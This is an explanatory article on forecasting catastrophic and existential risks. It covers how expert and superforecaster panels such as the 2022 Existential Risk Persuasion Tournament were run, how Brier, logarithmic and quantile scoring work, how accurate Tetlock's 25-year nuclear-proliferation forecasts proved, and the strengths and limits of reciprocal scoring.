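# Expert and superforecaster panels on catastrophic risk: how they are designed, how accurate they have been, and why they disagree

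## What superforecasters are, and why forecasts of catastrophe are hard to score

Since 2022, researchers have asked several panels to estimate the probability of a global catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an artificial intelligence (AI) system that kills a large part of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose president is the political scientist Philip Tetlock, ran most of these panels. They usually include both superforecasters and domain experts, who know a subject such as AI, biology or nuclear weapons. Superforecasters are generalists who ranked among the most accurate participants in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolved within about a year.

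The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran from June to October 2022, was the largest of the early panels. It had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to a post Hadshar co-authored with FRI. The experts gave higher probabilities of disaster than the superforecasters, and the gap was widest on AI. Much of the research since then is about why that gap exists or which group deserves more trust.

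The XPT defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, which at today's population means over 800 million deaths. It defines extinction as a fall of the human population below 5,000. Even the threshold for catastrophe is so high that it excludes the imagined great-power war that opens *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), which takes place in the 2030s and kills 600 million people, about ten times the toll of the Second World War.

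### Where superforecasters come from

Tetlock began in the 1980s by collecting probability forecasts from experts who studied or commented on politics for a living, then checking them against what happened. He published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. As a group the experts did badly, and often failed to beat crude rules such as assuming that nothing would change. Those Tetlock called hedgehogs, who explained most things through one big theory, did worse than the foxes, who drew on many. Karger and his co-authors also take from this work that forecasters, especially hedgehogs, make bolder forecasts and rely more on their theories when the forecasts will not be checked for a long time, as with questions about 2100.

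From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which research teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on geopolitical and economic questions. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered with the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers online, picked the most accurate 2% or so, named them superforecasters and had them work in teams. Dardaman and Gupta (2023) write in *Asking Better Questions* that the project won easily, even against the intelligence agency's own analysts. In an interview published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, said more modestly that the tournaments showed ordinary people could be as accurate as experts, or maybe more accurate,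 in some domains.

Some people in the top 2% of any large group are there by luck, but superforecasters also have real skill. If their results were only luck, they would fall back to the average in the next season, and most do not. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, describe forecasting skill as a stable trait, and found that intelligence, measured beforehand, consistently predicted accuracy over two seasons of a geopolitical tournament. But superforecasters earned part of their record in teams, where they could read and correct one another's work, and a superforecaster who fills in a survey alone does not have that help.

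The record is also limited to questions that resolved in months, on subjects that an intelligent newspaper reader can follow. Hadshar notes how little evidence there is that the accuracy carries over to technical fields, long horizons or unprecedented events. A forecast of AI-caused extinction by 2100 involves all three.

Calibration is also hard to check for very unlikely events. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the events to which she gives a 20% chance happen. At 0.4%, she would need to make hundreds of forecasts to expect even one of the events to happen. No forecaster's tournament record contains enough of these to distinguish someone who is right to say 0.4% from someone who should have said 1%.

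### How to score a forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. One obvious rule, which the *Scores FAQ* of the public forecasting site Metaculus uses as an example, is to score a forecaster by the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she said 80%, she gets 0.8 if the event occurs and 0.2 if it does not. This rule rewards exaggeration. If she believes the probability is 80%, she averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 by saying so, but 0.8 by claiming 100%.

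A proper scoring rule removes the temptation: a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting what she believes. The most common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. To see that the rule is proper, suppose she believes the probability is *b* but reports *p*. Her expected score is

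$$b(1-p)^2 + (1-b)p^2 = (p-b)^2 + b(1-b)$$

She cannot control the second term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *b*. Karger and colleagues use a version twice as large, running from 0 to 2, so always answering 50% scores 0.5 on their scale and 0.25 on the one above. Anyone comparing Brier scores between studies has to check which version each used.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability *f* that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and here higher is better, with 0 as the maximum:

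$$L = \ln(f)$$

The Brier and logarithmic rules treat rare events very differently. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.9998. These are nearly equal, although the second person thought the event a hundred times less likely. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. A forecaster who said 0% gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no later forecast can make up for, whereas under the Brier rule she takes the maximum penalty on that one question and can still recover. This is why Karger and his co-authors recommend logarithmic scoring for extreme risks.

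Karger and his co-authors also consider an objection to using a proper scoring rule. Underestimating the risk of extinction is a much worse mistake than overestimating it, so perhaps it should be penalized more heavily. But a forecaster would then have a reason to report a higher probability than she believes, and the reader could no longer tell her opinion from her caution. Karger and his co-authors want forecasters to report honest probabilities, and policymakers to account for the unequal stakes when they decide what to do. That seems right to me only if somebody does account for them. The paper concedes that policymakers may ignore any risk below some threshold, such as 1%, and proposes educating them.

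Many panel questions ask for a quantity instead of a yes or no. For these the forecaster gives quantiles: values that she thinks the outcome has a stated chance of not exceeding. In a sample question from Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, she has to estimate the dollar's closing value in rubles on a given day at the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% levels. FRI's researchers grade such answers with the S-score, which Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, describe as a strictly proper rule that works from the distance between each quantile and the outcome. The standard formula of this kind, for a level α, a forecast *q* and an outcome *x*, is

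$$S_\alpha(q,x) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(x-q) & \text{if } x \ge q \\ (1-\alpha)\,(q-x) & \text{if } x < q \end{cases}$$

The score for the whole range is the average of the scores at each level, and lower is better. At the 95% level, each ruble by which the outcome exceeds the forecast adds 0.95 to that level's score, and each ruble by which it falls short adds 0.05. Because an overshoot is penalized 19 times as heavily as a shortfall, the forecaster gets the best expected score by choosing the value she thinks the outcome has a 5% chance of exceeding, which is her 95% quantile.

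Suppose she answers 80, 86, 90, 95 and 105, and the dollar closes at 100 rubles. The five penalties are 1.0, 3.5, 5.0, 3.75 and 0.25, an average of 2.7. If the dollar had closed at 91, the average would have been 0.8. Because questions come in rubles, percentages and dollars per gallon, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues divide each error by the standard deviation of the series' past values in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, so that no question dominates just because of its units.

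Quantiles can be confusing at first, and a few of the 1,147 people whom Zhu and her co-authors recruited online gave a 75% value below their 50% value. But quantiles are better for identifying good forecasters. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first survey and in the fifth was 0.58 when they answered in quantiles, and only 0.26 when they spread probabilities over preset ranges.

### Why extinction forecasts escape the score

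All these rules need an outcome. At the end of the XPT the AI experts' median forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Suppose that 2100 comes and humanity is still there. The Bayes factor, which measures how strongly an observation favors one view over another, is the ratio of the probabilities that the two views gave to what happened:

$$\frac{1 - 0.0038}{1 - 0.03} = \frac{0.9962}{0.97} \approx 1.03$$

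After nearly eighty years without extinction, someone who began with equal trust in both groups would have moved only from 50% to 50.7% in favor of the superforecasters. Extinction would have favored the experts by a factor of 0.03/0.0038, or about 8 to 1, but nobody would have been alive to score the forecasts.

Raising the Bayes factor to 10 would take about 87 independent risks, each with the same 3% and 0.38% forecasts and none of them occurring. There are not that many, because there is only one human species and the ways it might end are not independent of each other. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that if one person says 1% and another says one in a million, and the event does not happen, you never really learn who was right.

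Forecasts of a catastrophe short of extinction are easier to test than forecasts of extinction, because people would survive to record the outcome. The experts put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 12%, and the superforecasters put it at 2%. If this doesn't happen, the result will favor the superforecasters by 1.11 to 1 (0.98/0.88). If it does, the result will favor the experts by 6 to 1. The result will still come too late to guide decisions now.

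Organizers therefore score other forecasts and use the results to judge the forecasts of catastrophe. They ask questions that will resolve within a few years, to see who understands the subject. They also ask participants to predict other people's forecasts, which can be checked at once. In one form of this, called reciprocal scoring, participants predict the median forecast of another skilled group. Finally, organizers ask for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of catastrophe if some earlier event happens and if it does not. Once the outcome of that event is known, each side of a disagreement can see how much to change its forecast.

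None of these solves the problem alone. Karger and colleagues describe the problem as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Questions that resolve quickly may have little to do with extinction, and two groups that predict each other perfectly may share the same misconception. When they wrote in 2022, no one knew how fast the link between short-run and long-run accuracy weakens.

### The case for each group

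The case for trusting experts is that they understand the mechanisms behind a risk. Someone who works on AI can see why systems improve, which safeguards exist and how they might fail, and may notice a change long before it shows up in any statistic. Forecasters who start from base rates, the frequency of similar events in the past, depend on the future resembling that past. Base rates are a poor guide to extinction anyway, because any species able to estimate its own risk has necessarily survived so far. Karger concedes in his interview that if AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier understand it, a good record on ordinary geopolitical questions may not count for much.

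Superforecasters have the advantage of having put probabilities on hundreds of uncertain events and found out how often they were wrong, which few experts have done. They also use base rates, which makes them less likely to be misled by a plausible story. Each step in a six-step path to disaster can sound convincing, but if each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of the whole sequence is under 2%. Three months before the XPT began, Karger and his co-authors wrote that they expected superforecasters to predict more accurately than specialists. They thought specialists raise more false alarms that fit their own theories and are slower to notice when events depart from those theories. They also expected specialists to be better at naming the early events worth watching. These were guesses, and one of the co-authors was Tetlock, who is known for his work on superforecasters.

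Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' figures. People may be bad at telling one in a thousand from one in a million, he says, in which case both figures could be far too high, though both could also be too low. He suggests that anyone who has to act on the numbers work through the decision with 0.3% and again with 3%, to see whether the disagreement changes the answer.

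## Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, scored up to 25 years later

Little evidence exists on how well people forecast over decades. According to *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, most old long-range forecasts are too vague to check and carry no probabilities. Tetlock's early work on political experts, a partial exception, included some 25-year questions, but none had come due when he published his results in 2005.

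In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997 and that had come due by 2022. The study is small, and Tetlock had not planned it carefully. Few people expected to find any skill 25 years out, so he asked the long-range questions only occasionally, as a side project.

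### The forecasters and the questions

In 1988 Tetlock questioned 13 people. Four counted as specialists in nuclear proliferation because they said a good portion of their career had involved nuclear weapons, nuclear strategy or proliferation. In 1997 he questioned 34 people and used a stricter test, which required specialists to have written articles or other analysis on the subject. Eleven passed it for proliferation and nine for border changes and secession. The others, the generalists, were highly educated but had not been selected for accuracy.

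In both years the forecasters gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The declaration had to follow at least one verifiable test explosion. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether part of a country would break away, or whether a border between two countries would move. They spent about a minute on each country and chose from a scale that rose in steps of 10 percentage points. Tetlock told them to round down to zero if a probability seemed closer to zero than to 10%, and 65% of answers were zero.

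Tetlock and colleagues chose these topics to give forecasters a fair chance of showing skill. Nobody can name the US president 25 years ahead, so a test made of such questions would find no skill in anyone. Other questions are too easy, since it takes no expertise to see that Pakistan is more likely than Iceland to build a nuclear bomb. Borders and nuclear status change rarely, but some of the causes are known in advance, so forecasters can judge how those causes raise the risk even if they can't predict when change will come. The team required that change occur in between 5% and 25% of cases over 25 years, and they left out countries with no realistic prospect of change. Because these questions were favorable, forecasters would probably do worse on a random sample of questions about world politics.

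Three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea, which first tested a weapon in 2006. Tetlock had asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both 1988 and 1997, so each counts twice, and 5 of the 42 proliferation questions (12%) had a yes answer within 25 years. So did 9 of the 40 questions on borders and secession (23%), including those on South Sudan's secession and changes to Russia's borders with Ukraine and Georgia.

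### Where the specialists did better

The table gives average Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better. It also includes two simple baselines: forecasting 0% every time, and giving every country the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997.

| Topic and horizon | Questions that came true | Always 0% | True frequency | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
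| Proliferation, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists clearly beat generalists on nuclear proliferation. In their 25-year forecasts, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to countries that acquired nuclear weapons and 9% to those that did not, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. The two groups scored the same on borders and secession.

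Proliferation specialists raised fewer false alarms than generalists. When the specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. Both groups overestimated proliferation over 25 years, the specialists by 4 percentage points on average and the generalists by 6. One theory is that experts exaggerate the dangers they study because those dangers make their work important, which would have led the specialists to raise more false alarms than the generalists. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock made a similar prediction in 2022, that specialists would raise more false alarms than superforecasters.

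The forecasts show no sign of a general tendency to exaggerate, either. On borders, both groups gave probabilities that were slightly too low. By contrast, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found that users of the public forecasting sites Metaculus and PredictionBook overestimated the chance that events would happen, and more so at longer horizons.

The specialists may have succeeded by chance. Tetlock and colleagues report that the specialists' lead is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the test treats 126 pairs of scores as independent, even though the same country appears at three horizons and often in both years. Only three countries acquired nuclear weapons, so a forecaster who happened to be right about Pakistan and North Korea would do well on most of the questions that mattered.

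Another objection is that the specialists gained their lead on easy cases, by confidently ruling out countries such as Sweden and Brazil. Tetlock and colleagues answer that the specialists still lead when they count only the three countries that went nuclear. This is a weak test, because anyone who gives higher probabilities scores better on those three. A second test is more convincing because it adds Iran and other countries that monitoring agencies were watching in 1997, most of which never built a bomb, and the specialists still lead.

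### Why knowledge helped on one topic only

*Futures & Foresight Science*, which published the study, also published comments by three political scientists. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Paul Poast suggests that proliferation is so technical that a well-informed newspaper reader will miss important things and overestimate how easy it is to develop a weapon. Border disputes need less technical knowledge, so a generalist can follow them about as well as a specialist.

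Poast is also impressed that the forecasters classified over 90% of cases correctly, counting a forecast below 50% as a "no" and one above 50% as a "yes". The specialists were right 96% of the time on proliferation and 90% on borders, but someone who always said "no" would have been right about 92% and 85% of the time.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024) answers all three commentators. Meliorism is its name for the view that some long-range forecasting is possible, which radical skeptics deny. The paper agrees with Daniel Treisman, who argued that expertise helps most when events follow causes that are regular but not obvious. Generalists also get the answer right if the causes are obvious, and nobody does if there is no regularity. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, whereas borders change for many unrelated reasons. Few people are experts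 on Sri Lanka, Iraq, Canada and Spain at once.

More specifically, Etel Solingen suggested that the generalists might have reasoned from neorealism, a popular theory of international politics in which states live in anarchy and have to be able to defend themselves. Someone who believed this would expect rich or threatened countries to want the bomb. Tetlock and colleagues checked eight such countries and found that the generalists gave higher probabilities than the specialists did for all except Germany and Iran. For example, the generalists gave 14% for Saudi Arabia and 10% for Japan, while the specialists gave 6% and 5%.

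The paper takes this as support for Solingen, but the generalists may have had no theory and just known less, which would pull their answers toward the middle. The paper's own figures suggest this simpler explanation, because the generalists also gave higher probabilities to the 12 remaining candidates that did not go nuclear, 8% on average against 4%, and lower ones to the three countries that did.

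Poast's main criticism is that yes-or-no forecasts are the wrong thing to test, because a good theory predicts what will happen under which conditions. His example is the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to large-scale war, assuming that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, and Poast concludes that the forecast was quite accurate. That is too generous, because a forecast is untested if its condition never comes about. The authors still accept his broader point. A government told that Iran has a 30% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons would learn more from hearing how sanctions or a military threat would change that figure.

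### How fast accuracy fell

Everyone's Brier scores got worse over longer periods, by about 0.002 per year on proliferation and 0.005 per year on borders. This is partly because more events happen over a longer period, which makes it harder to score close to zero regardless of skill. It is fairer to compare the forecasters with the baseline that uses the true frequency. On borders, their error was about a third lower than the baseline's at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth lower at 25. On proliferation, the specialists' error was about two-thirds lower than the baseline's at 10 years and still half lower at 25.

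The reply includes the area under the curve, a measure that depends less on how many events happened. It is the chance that, given one case where the event occurred and one where it did not, forecasters gave the higher probability to the case where it occurred, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Between forecasts looking 5 years ahead and those looking 25 years ahead, scores on proliferation fell only from 0.98 to 0.97 for specialists and from 0.93 to 0.89 for generalists. On borders, both groups fell from 0.86 to 0.75. So accuracy does not fall at the same rate for every subject.

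Averaging several people's forecasts helped at every horizon, and most at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement among forecasts that far ahead is random error, which averaging removes.

They also checked whether people's answers fit together over time. If the risk in each period is *f* and stays constant, the risk over *T* periods is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^T$$

Someone who gives an event a 10% chance in five years should therefore give it 19% in ten years and 41% in twenty-five. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their later figures by less than the formula requires, seemingly because they anchored on their first answer. The proliferation specialists came closest to the formula. Forecasts to 2100 are likely to contain the same error, which would make them too low.

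### If history had gone differently

Some of the outcomes were close, so in 2022 the researchers and their colleagues rescored the old forecasts as if events since 1997 that could plausibly have gone the other way had done so. On proliferation they found one candidate, an Iranian bomb. If Iran had become a nuclear power between 2008 and 2022, the specialists' lead would have grown slightly, since on average they had given Iran a 52% chance over 25 years and the generalists had given it 46%. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed Iran, both groups would have scored much worse and the lead would have shrunk from 0.03 to 0.02 in Brier score. The two groups' border forecasts would still have scored about the same if Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had seceded.

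A nuclear war would have changed the result. In 1997 Tetlock asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. These were the average answers:

| Horizon | Proliferation specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used one by 2022, so the specialists had the better Brier score over the first two horizons, 0.01 against 0.06. If a war had broken out before 2007, their score would have been worse, 0.85 against 0.73. If it had broken out between 2007 and 2022, the scores would have been 0.40 and 0.37. The logarithmic rule widens the gap in both cases. Tetlock and colleagues point out that this follows from logic alone, because a disaster will always make experts look worse if they thought it less likely than other people did. Like Karger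 and his co-authors in 2022, they recommend logarithmic scoring for such questions.

The specialists' better score on nuclear war is weak evidence of skill, because when a single event doesn't happen, the best score goes to whoever gave it the lowest probability. The Bayes factor from 25 years without nuclear use is 0.89/0.82, or about 1.09 to 1 in the specialists' favor, which is too small to change anyone's view much.

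Forecasters' views of nuclear deterrence did predict their answers. Those who thought deterrence fragile gave much higher probabilities of war than those who thought it robust, and the correlation was stronger at longer horizons, reaching 0.77 in absolute value at 100 years. Specialists and generalists held almost the same views on deterrence, on average, and by the 100-year horizon their forecasts were almost the same too.

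### From 25 years to a century

Tetlock and colleagues extended their results to 50 and 100 years by fitting a curve to the Brier scores:

$$\text{Brier}(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/\alpha)^{-\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the horizon in years, and α and β set how fast the error rises from zero toward 1. The curve implies that shortly after 50 years, border forecasts become no better than answering 50% to every question, while the proliferation specialists still do better than that at 100 years. But the curve is based on only three horizons, and answering 50% to every question is a low standard. Always answering 0% would beat it if fewer than a quarter of the events happened.

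Research on economic forecasts gives another reason not to extend the curve too far. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2026) tested simple statistical models on long historical records of 10 economic variables. Some models gave reasonably well-calibrated ranges 10 and 25 years ahead, but Lunsford and West concluded in an earlier draft that good calibration was not possible at 50 years. They tested models, not people, but their results show that a method that works at 25 years can fail at 50.

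The choice of questions also affects how accurate forecasts appear. niplav, a blogger who analyzed data from Metaculus and PredictionBook, found that forecasts made long before the outcome were generally less accurate, but that longer-range questions got more accurate forecasts than shorter-range ones. One possible reason is that people ask easier questions about the distant future. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose easier questions for it, and their rule that change must occur in at least 5% of cases excludes anything like human extinction, which has never happened.

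The study shows that specialists can beat educated generalists over 25 years on a technical subject. It cannot show whether they would beat superforecasters, because Tetlock picked the generalists before anyone had identified superforecasters by their track records. Its scale also could not have recorded the disagreement over extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament, because the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% would both have become zero. The authors now regret the scale and would rather ask whether an event will ever happen and, if so, by what date it becomes 25%, 50% or 75% likely to have happened. This would let forecasters express risks as small as they like.

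## How the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was run

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered the same questions and could give forecasts far below 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute paid them to explain their reasoning and try to change one another's minds.

### Who took part

To find experts, FRI contacted organizations that work on existential risk, university departments, and research laboratories in universities and companies. It also advertised on blogs and Twitter, and hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts independently classified the applicants by their publications and work history. When they disagreed, a third analyst decided after a group discussion. FRI offered places to the applicants with the most expertise.

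Of the 80 experts, 32 specialized in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate. The other 15 were "general" experts, who studied long-run risks to humanity as a whole. These figures come from the working paper that FRI released with its post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Some other posts, including Hadshar's and *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, swap the totals for experts and superforecasters. The working paper's totals are more likely to be right, because its breakdown by field adds up to 80 experts.

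The label "expert" covered well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, but also graduate students with a background in synthetic biology and generalists at think tanks. In a survey, 44% of the experts said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year (about four hours a week) working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Most of the experts either did less than that or didn't count their ordinary research as work on existential risk.

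In their notice inviting experts to apply, the organizers asked for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on how engaged and accurate a participant was. At the minimum hours, $2,000 comes to between $42 and $56 an hour. They also promised $2,000 each to ten people who filled in the application form, with better odds for those who answered its forecasting questions accurately.

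### The questions and the four stages

The tournament had 172 questions, many of which asked about the same event by different dates. The notice described short-run questions as looking less than three years ahead, medium-run questions about ten years, and long-run questions thirty years or more. For example:

- **Short-run:** What is the best score an AI system will have achieved by mid-2025 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems?
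- **Medium-run:** What is the probability that AI will have caused a catastrophe by 2030?
- **Long-run:** What is the probability that AI will have caused human extinction by 2100?

The tournament included short-run questions partly to test the long-run forecasts. FRI wanted to know whether forecasters who were more accurate on the short-run questions gave higher or lower forecasts of existential risk, as it explains in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

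Participants went through four stages:

1. They made their forecasts alone.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion.
3. Superforecasters and experts worked together in mixed teams.
4. Each team saw the reasoning of another team, and its members could revise once more before forecasts closed on 31 October 2022.

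FRI rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The second reward could matter only from stage two, when participants began to read one another's reasons. In stage three, it gave each group a reason to try to persuade the other. In stage four, a team's explanations had to make sense to people who had missed its discussions.

This order let FRI see what each group thought before it met the other, but it also meant that the groups met late. One participant recalled that by then they had been working for months, and FRI no longer required them to post in the forum as it had in the first team stage. Others said that they had lost motivation, or that written comment threads were a poor way to work through complicated disagreements. So the XPT was a weaker test of persuasion than four months of discussion might suggest.

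### How reciprocal scoring works

For forecasts about 2050 or 2100, FRI used reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had described in *Reciprocal Scoring*. In the standard version, an organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that do not communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer the prediction is.

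Forecasters might try to guess a popular answer instead of looking for the right one. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three hypothetical forecasters predicting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer.

Any of the three answers can be stable. If everyone else says 0, Anna loses her prize by giving any other answer, even if she has good reason to think the true figure is 500 million. Game theorists call this an equilibrium because nobody can gain by being the only one to change their answer.

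Now suppose Anna always does the serious modeling. If Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group will do so, their best choice is to do it too, which leaves only the 500 million equilibrium. This requires that the prize be worth the effort and that everyone believe people who work hard on the question will reach the same answer.

A second model in the paper shows why a larger prize should produce more careful forecasts. Each forecaster chooses an amount of effort *e*, which gives her an estimate *θᵢ* of the true value *θ*. Her estimate is right on average and has a variance of 1/*e*, so more effort makes it more precise. She then submits a forecast *f* and receives

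$$U = -\alpha(f-\theta)^2 - \pi(f-\bar f)^2 - C(e)$$

Here *α* is how much she cares about being right, *π* is the size of the prize for matching the others, *f̄* is the average of everyone's forecasts, and *C(e)* is the cost of her effort. Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she expects the truth to be and what she expects the others to say:

$$f = \frac{\alpha\,E[\theta\mid\theta_i] + \pi\,E[\bar f\mid\theta_i]}{\alpha+\pi}$$

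If the others report their own estimates honestly, and there are many of them, their average will be close to the truth. Her best guess of both quantities is then her own estimate, *θᵢ*, so she reports that. Her expected loss from both kinds of error is (*α* + *π*)/*e*, and she keeps working until

$$C'(e) = \frac{\alpha+\pi}{e^2}$$

A larger prize raises the right-hand side, so the forecaster works harder. Without reciprocal scoring, her only motivation on a question about 2100 would be *α*, her own interest in the truth.

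Both arguments depend on forecasters expecting careful people to agree, but forecasters in the XPT had reason to expect disagreement. Suppose an AI expert believes the risk of extinction is 10% and knows that superforecasters tend to say less than 1%. If her prize depends on matching the superforecasters, she has an incentive to report their number instead of her own.

Organizers can avoid this problem by asking participants for both their own forecasts and predictions of other people's. In their 2022 plan for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues proposed pairing each long-run question with a second one about what other forecasters would say, which they called "shadowing". XPT participants gave both kinds of answer. But a prize for predicting other people's forecasts doesn't directly reward honesty or care in a participant's own forecast. The predictions show who understands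 the other group's views, and organizers then have to assume that those people also have better views about the future.

### The 2021 experiment

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers they could check. On 4 and 5 June 2021, they recruited people through Prolific, an online service for finding survey participants, and asked them ten questions about 30 June. These covered COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, the oil price, the S&P 500 stock index, the weather and the number of earthquakes. Participants gave 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles for each question.

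Of the 1,479 people who finished, the researchers excluded 195 for failing attention or comprehension checks, taking less than 15 minutes or giving impossible answers. They had published these rules and their main analysis plan in advance. They had also assigned people at random to one of three groups:

- People in the Brier group competed for five $100 prizes for the forecasts closest to what happened.
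- People in the reciprocal group competed for the same prizes, but for the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters.
- People in the control group could win $100 only in a random draw, so accuracy earned them nothing.

Another 17 superforecasters answered under the same rules as the Brier group. The table shows the median error in each group, on a scale where the control group's average is 0 and lower is better.

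| Group | People | Error of the 50% forecast | Error across all five quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, the error of the 50% forecast, the reciprocal and Brier groups scored almost the same (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. Across all five quantiles, the Brier group was slightly more accurate than the reciprocal group (p = 0.03). According to the paper's abstract, the two methods were equally accurate, but this is true only of the main measure. The two groups also put in similar effort, a median of 41 minutes for the Brier group and 44 for the reciprocal group.

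The reciprocal group was not especially good at predicting the superforecasters' answers. Its median forecast for new COVID-19 cases in India on 30 June was 121,739, close to the Brier group's 118,030 and well above the superforecasters' 75,362. This fits the theory that people trying to predict skilled forecasters just give their own best guess.

The experiment provides little evidence about forecasts for 2100, because its questions resolved in less than four weeks and each came with a link to past data. Someone who looks up the current oil price can already roughly predict both the superforecasters' and the market's forecasts. There is no such data on extinction from AI, and skilled forecasters disagree with each other about the risk.

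### When forecasters agree and are wrong

In the summer of 2020, the same researchers had used reciprocal scoring to ask how many lives various US policies would save from COVID-19. They recruited two teams of about a dozen people with excellent forecasting records. Each person predicted the number of deaths in 2020 and 2021, first with no new policy and then with each of 13 policies or policy combinations, such as a mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order.

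The forecasters had to assume that the government introduced each policy immediately. An ordinary conditional forecast would have been misleading, because a mask mandate is more likely when many people are dying. Even someone who is sure that masks save lives might predict more deaths if a mandate passes.

The teams worked separately but ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. Karger and colleagues take this as a sign that the method gives stable answers. Later research supported part of the ranking, such as the small benefit from banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But the forecasters thought a stay-at-home order would save more lives than any other single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked. Karger and colleagues suggest that the forecasts and studies differ partly because the order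 in the question was stricter than most real ones.

The forecasters agreed on policies, but their forecasts of total deaths were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the United States reported almost 379,000. For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000 and the median 95% quantile was 300,000, but the country had reported nearly 317,000 deaths that year by the end of September.

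Reciprocal scoring cannot detect an error that all the forecasters share. Suppose that, in the model above, everyone's estimates are too low by the same amount. Their forecasts and the average forecast fall together, so the distance between them stays the same and nobody's score drops. An organizer who looked only at the reciprocal scores would think the forecasters had done well.

Forecasters may also settle on an obvious number. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, meaning an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. That works if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy. But a well-known published estimate can also be a Schelling point, such as the 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI that the philosopher Toby Ord gave in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. A forecaster who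 wanted to save time could have predicted that others would stay close to that number.

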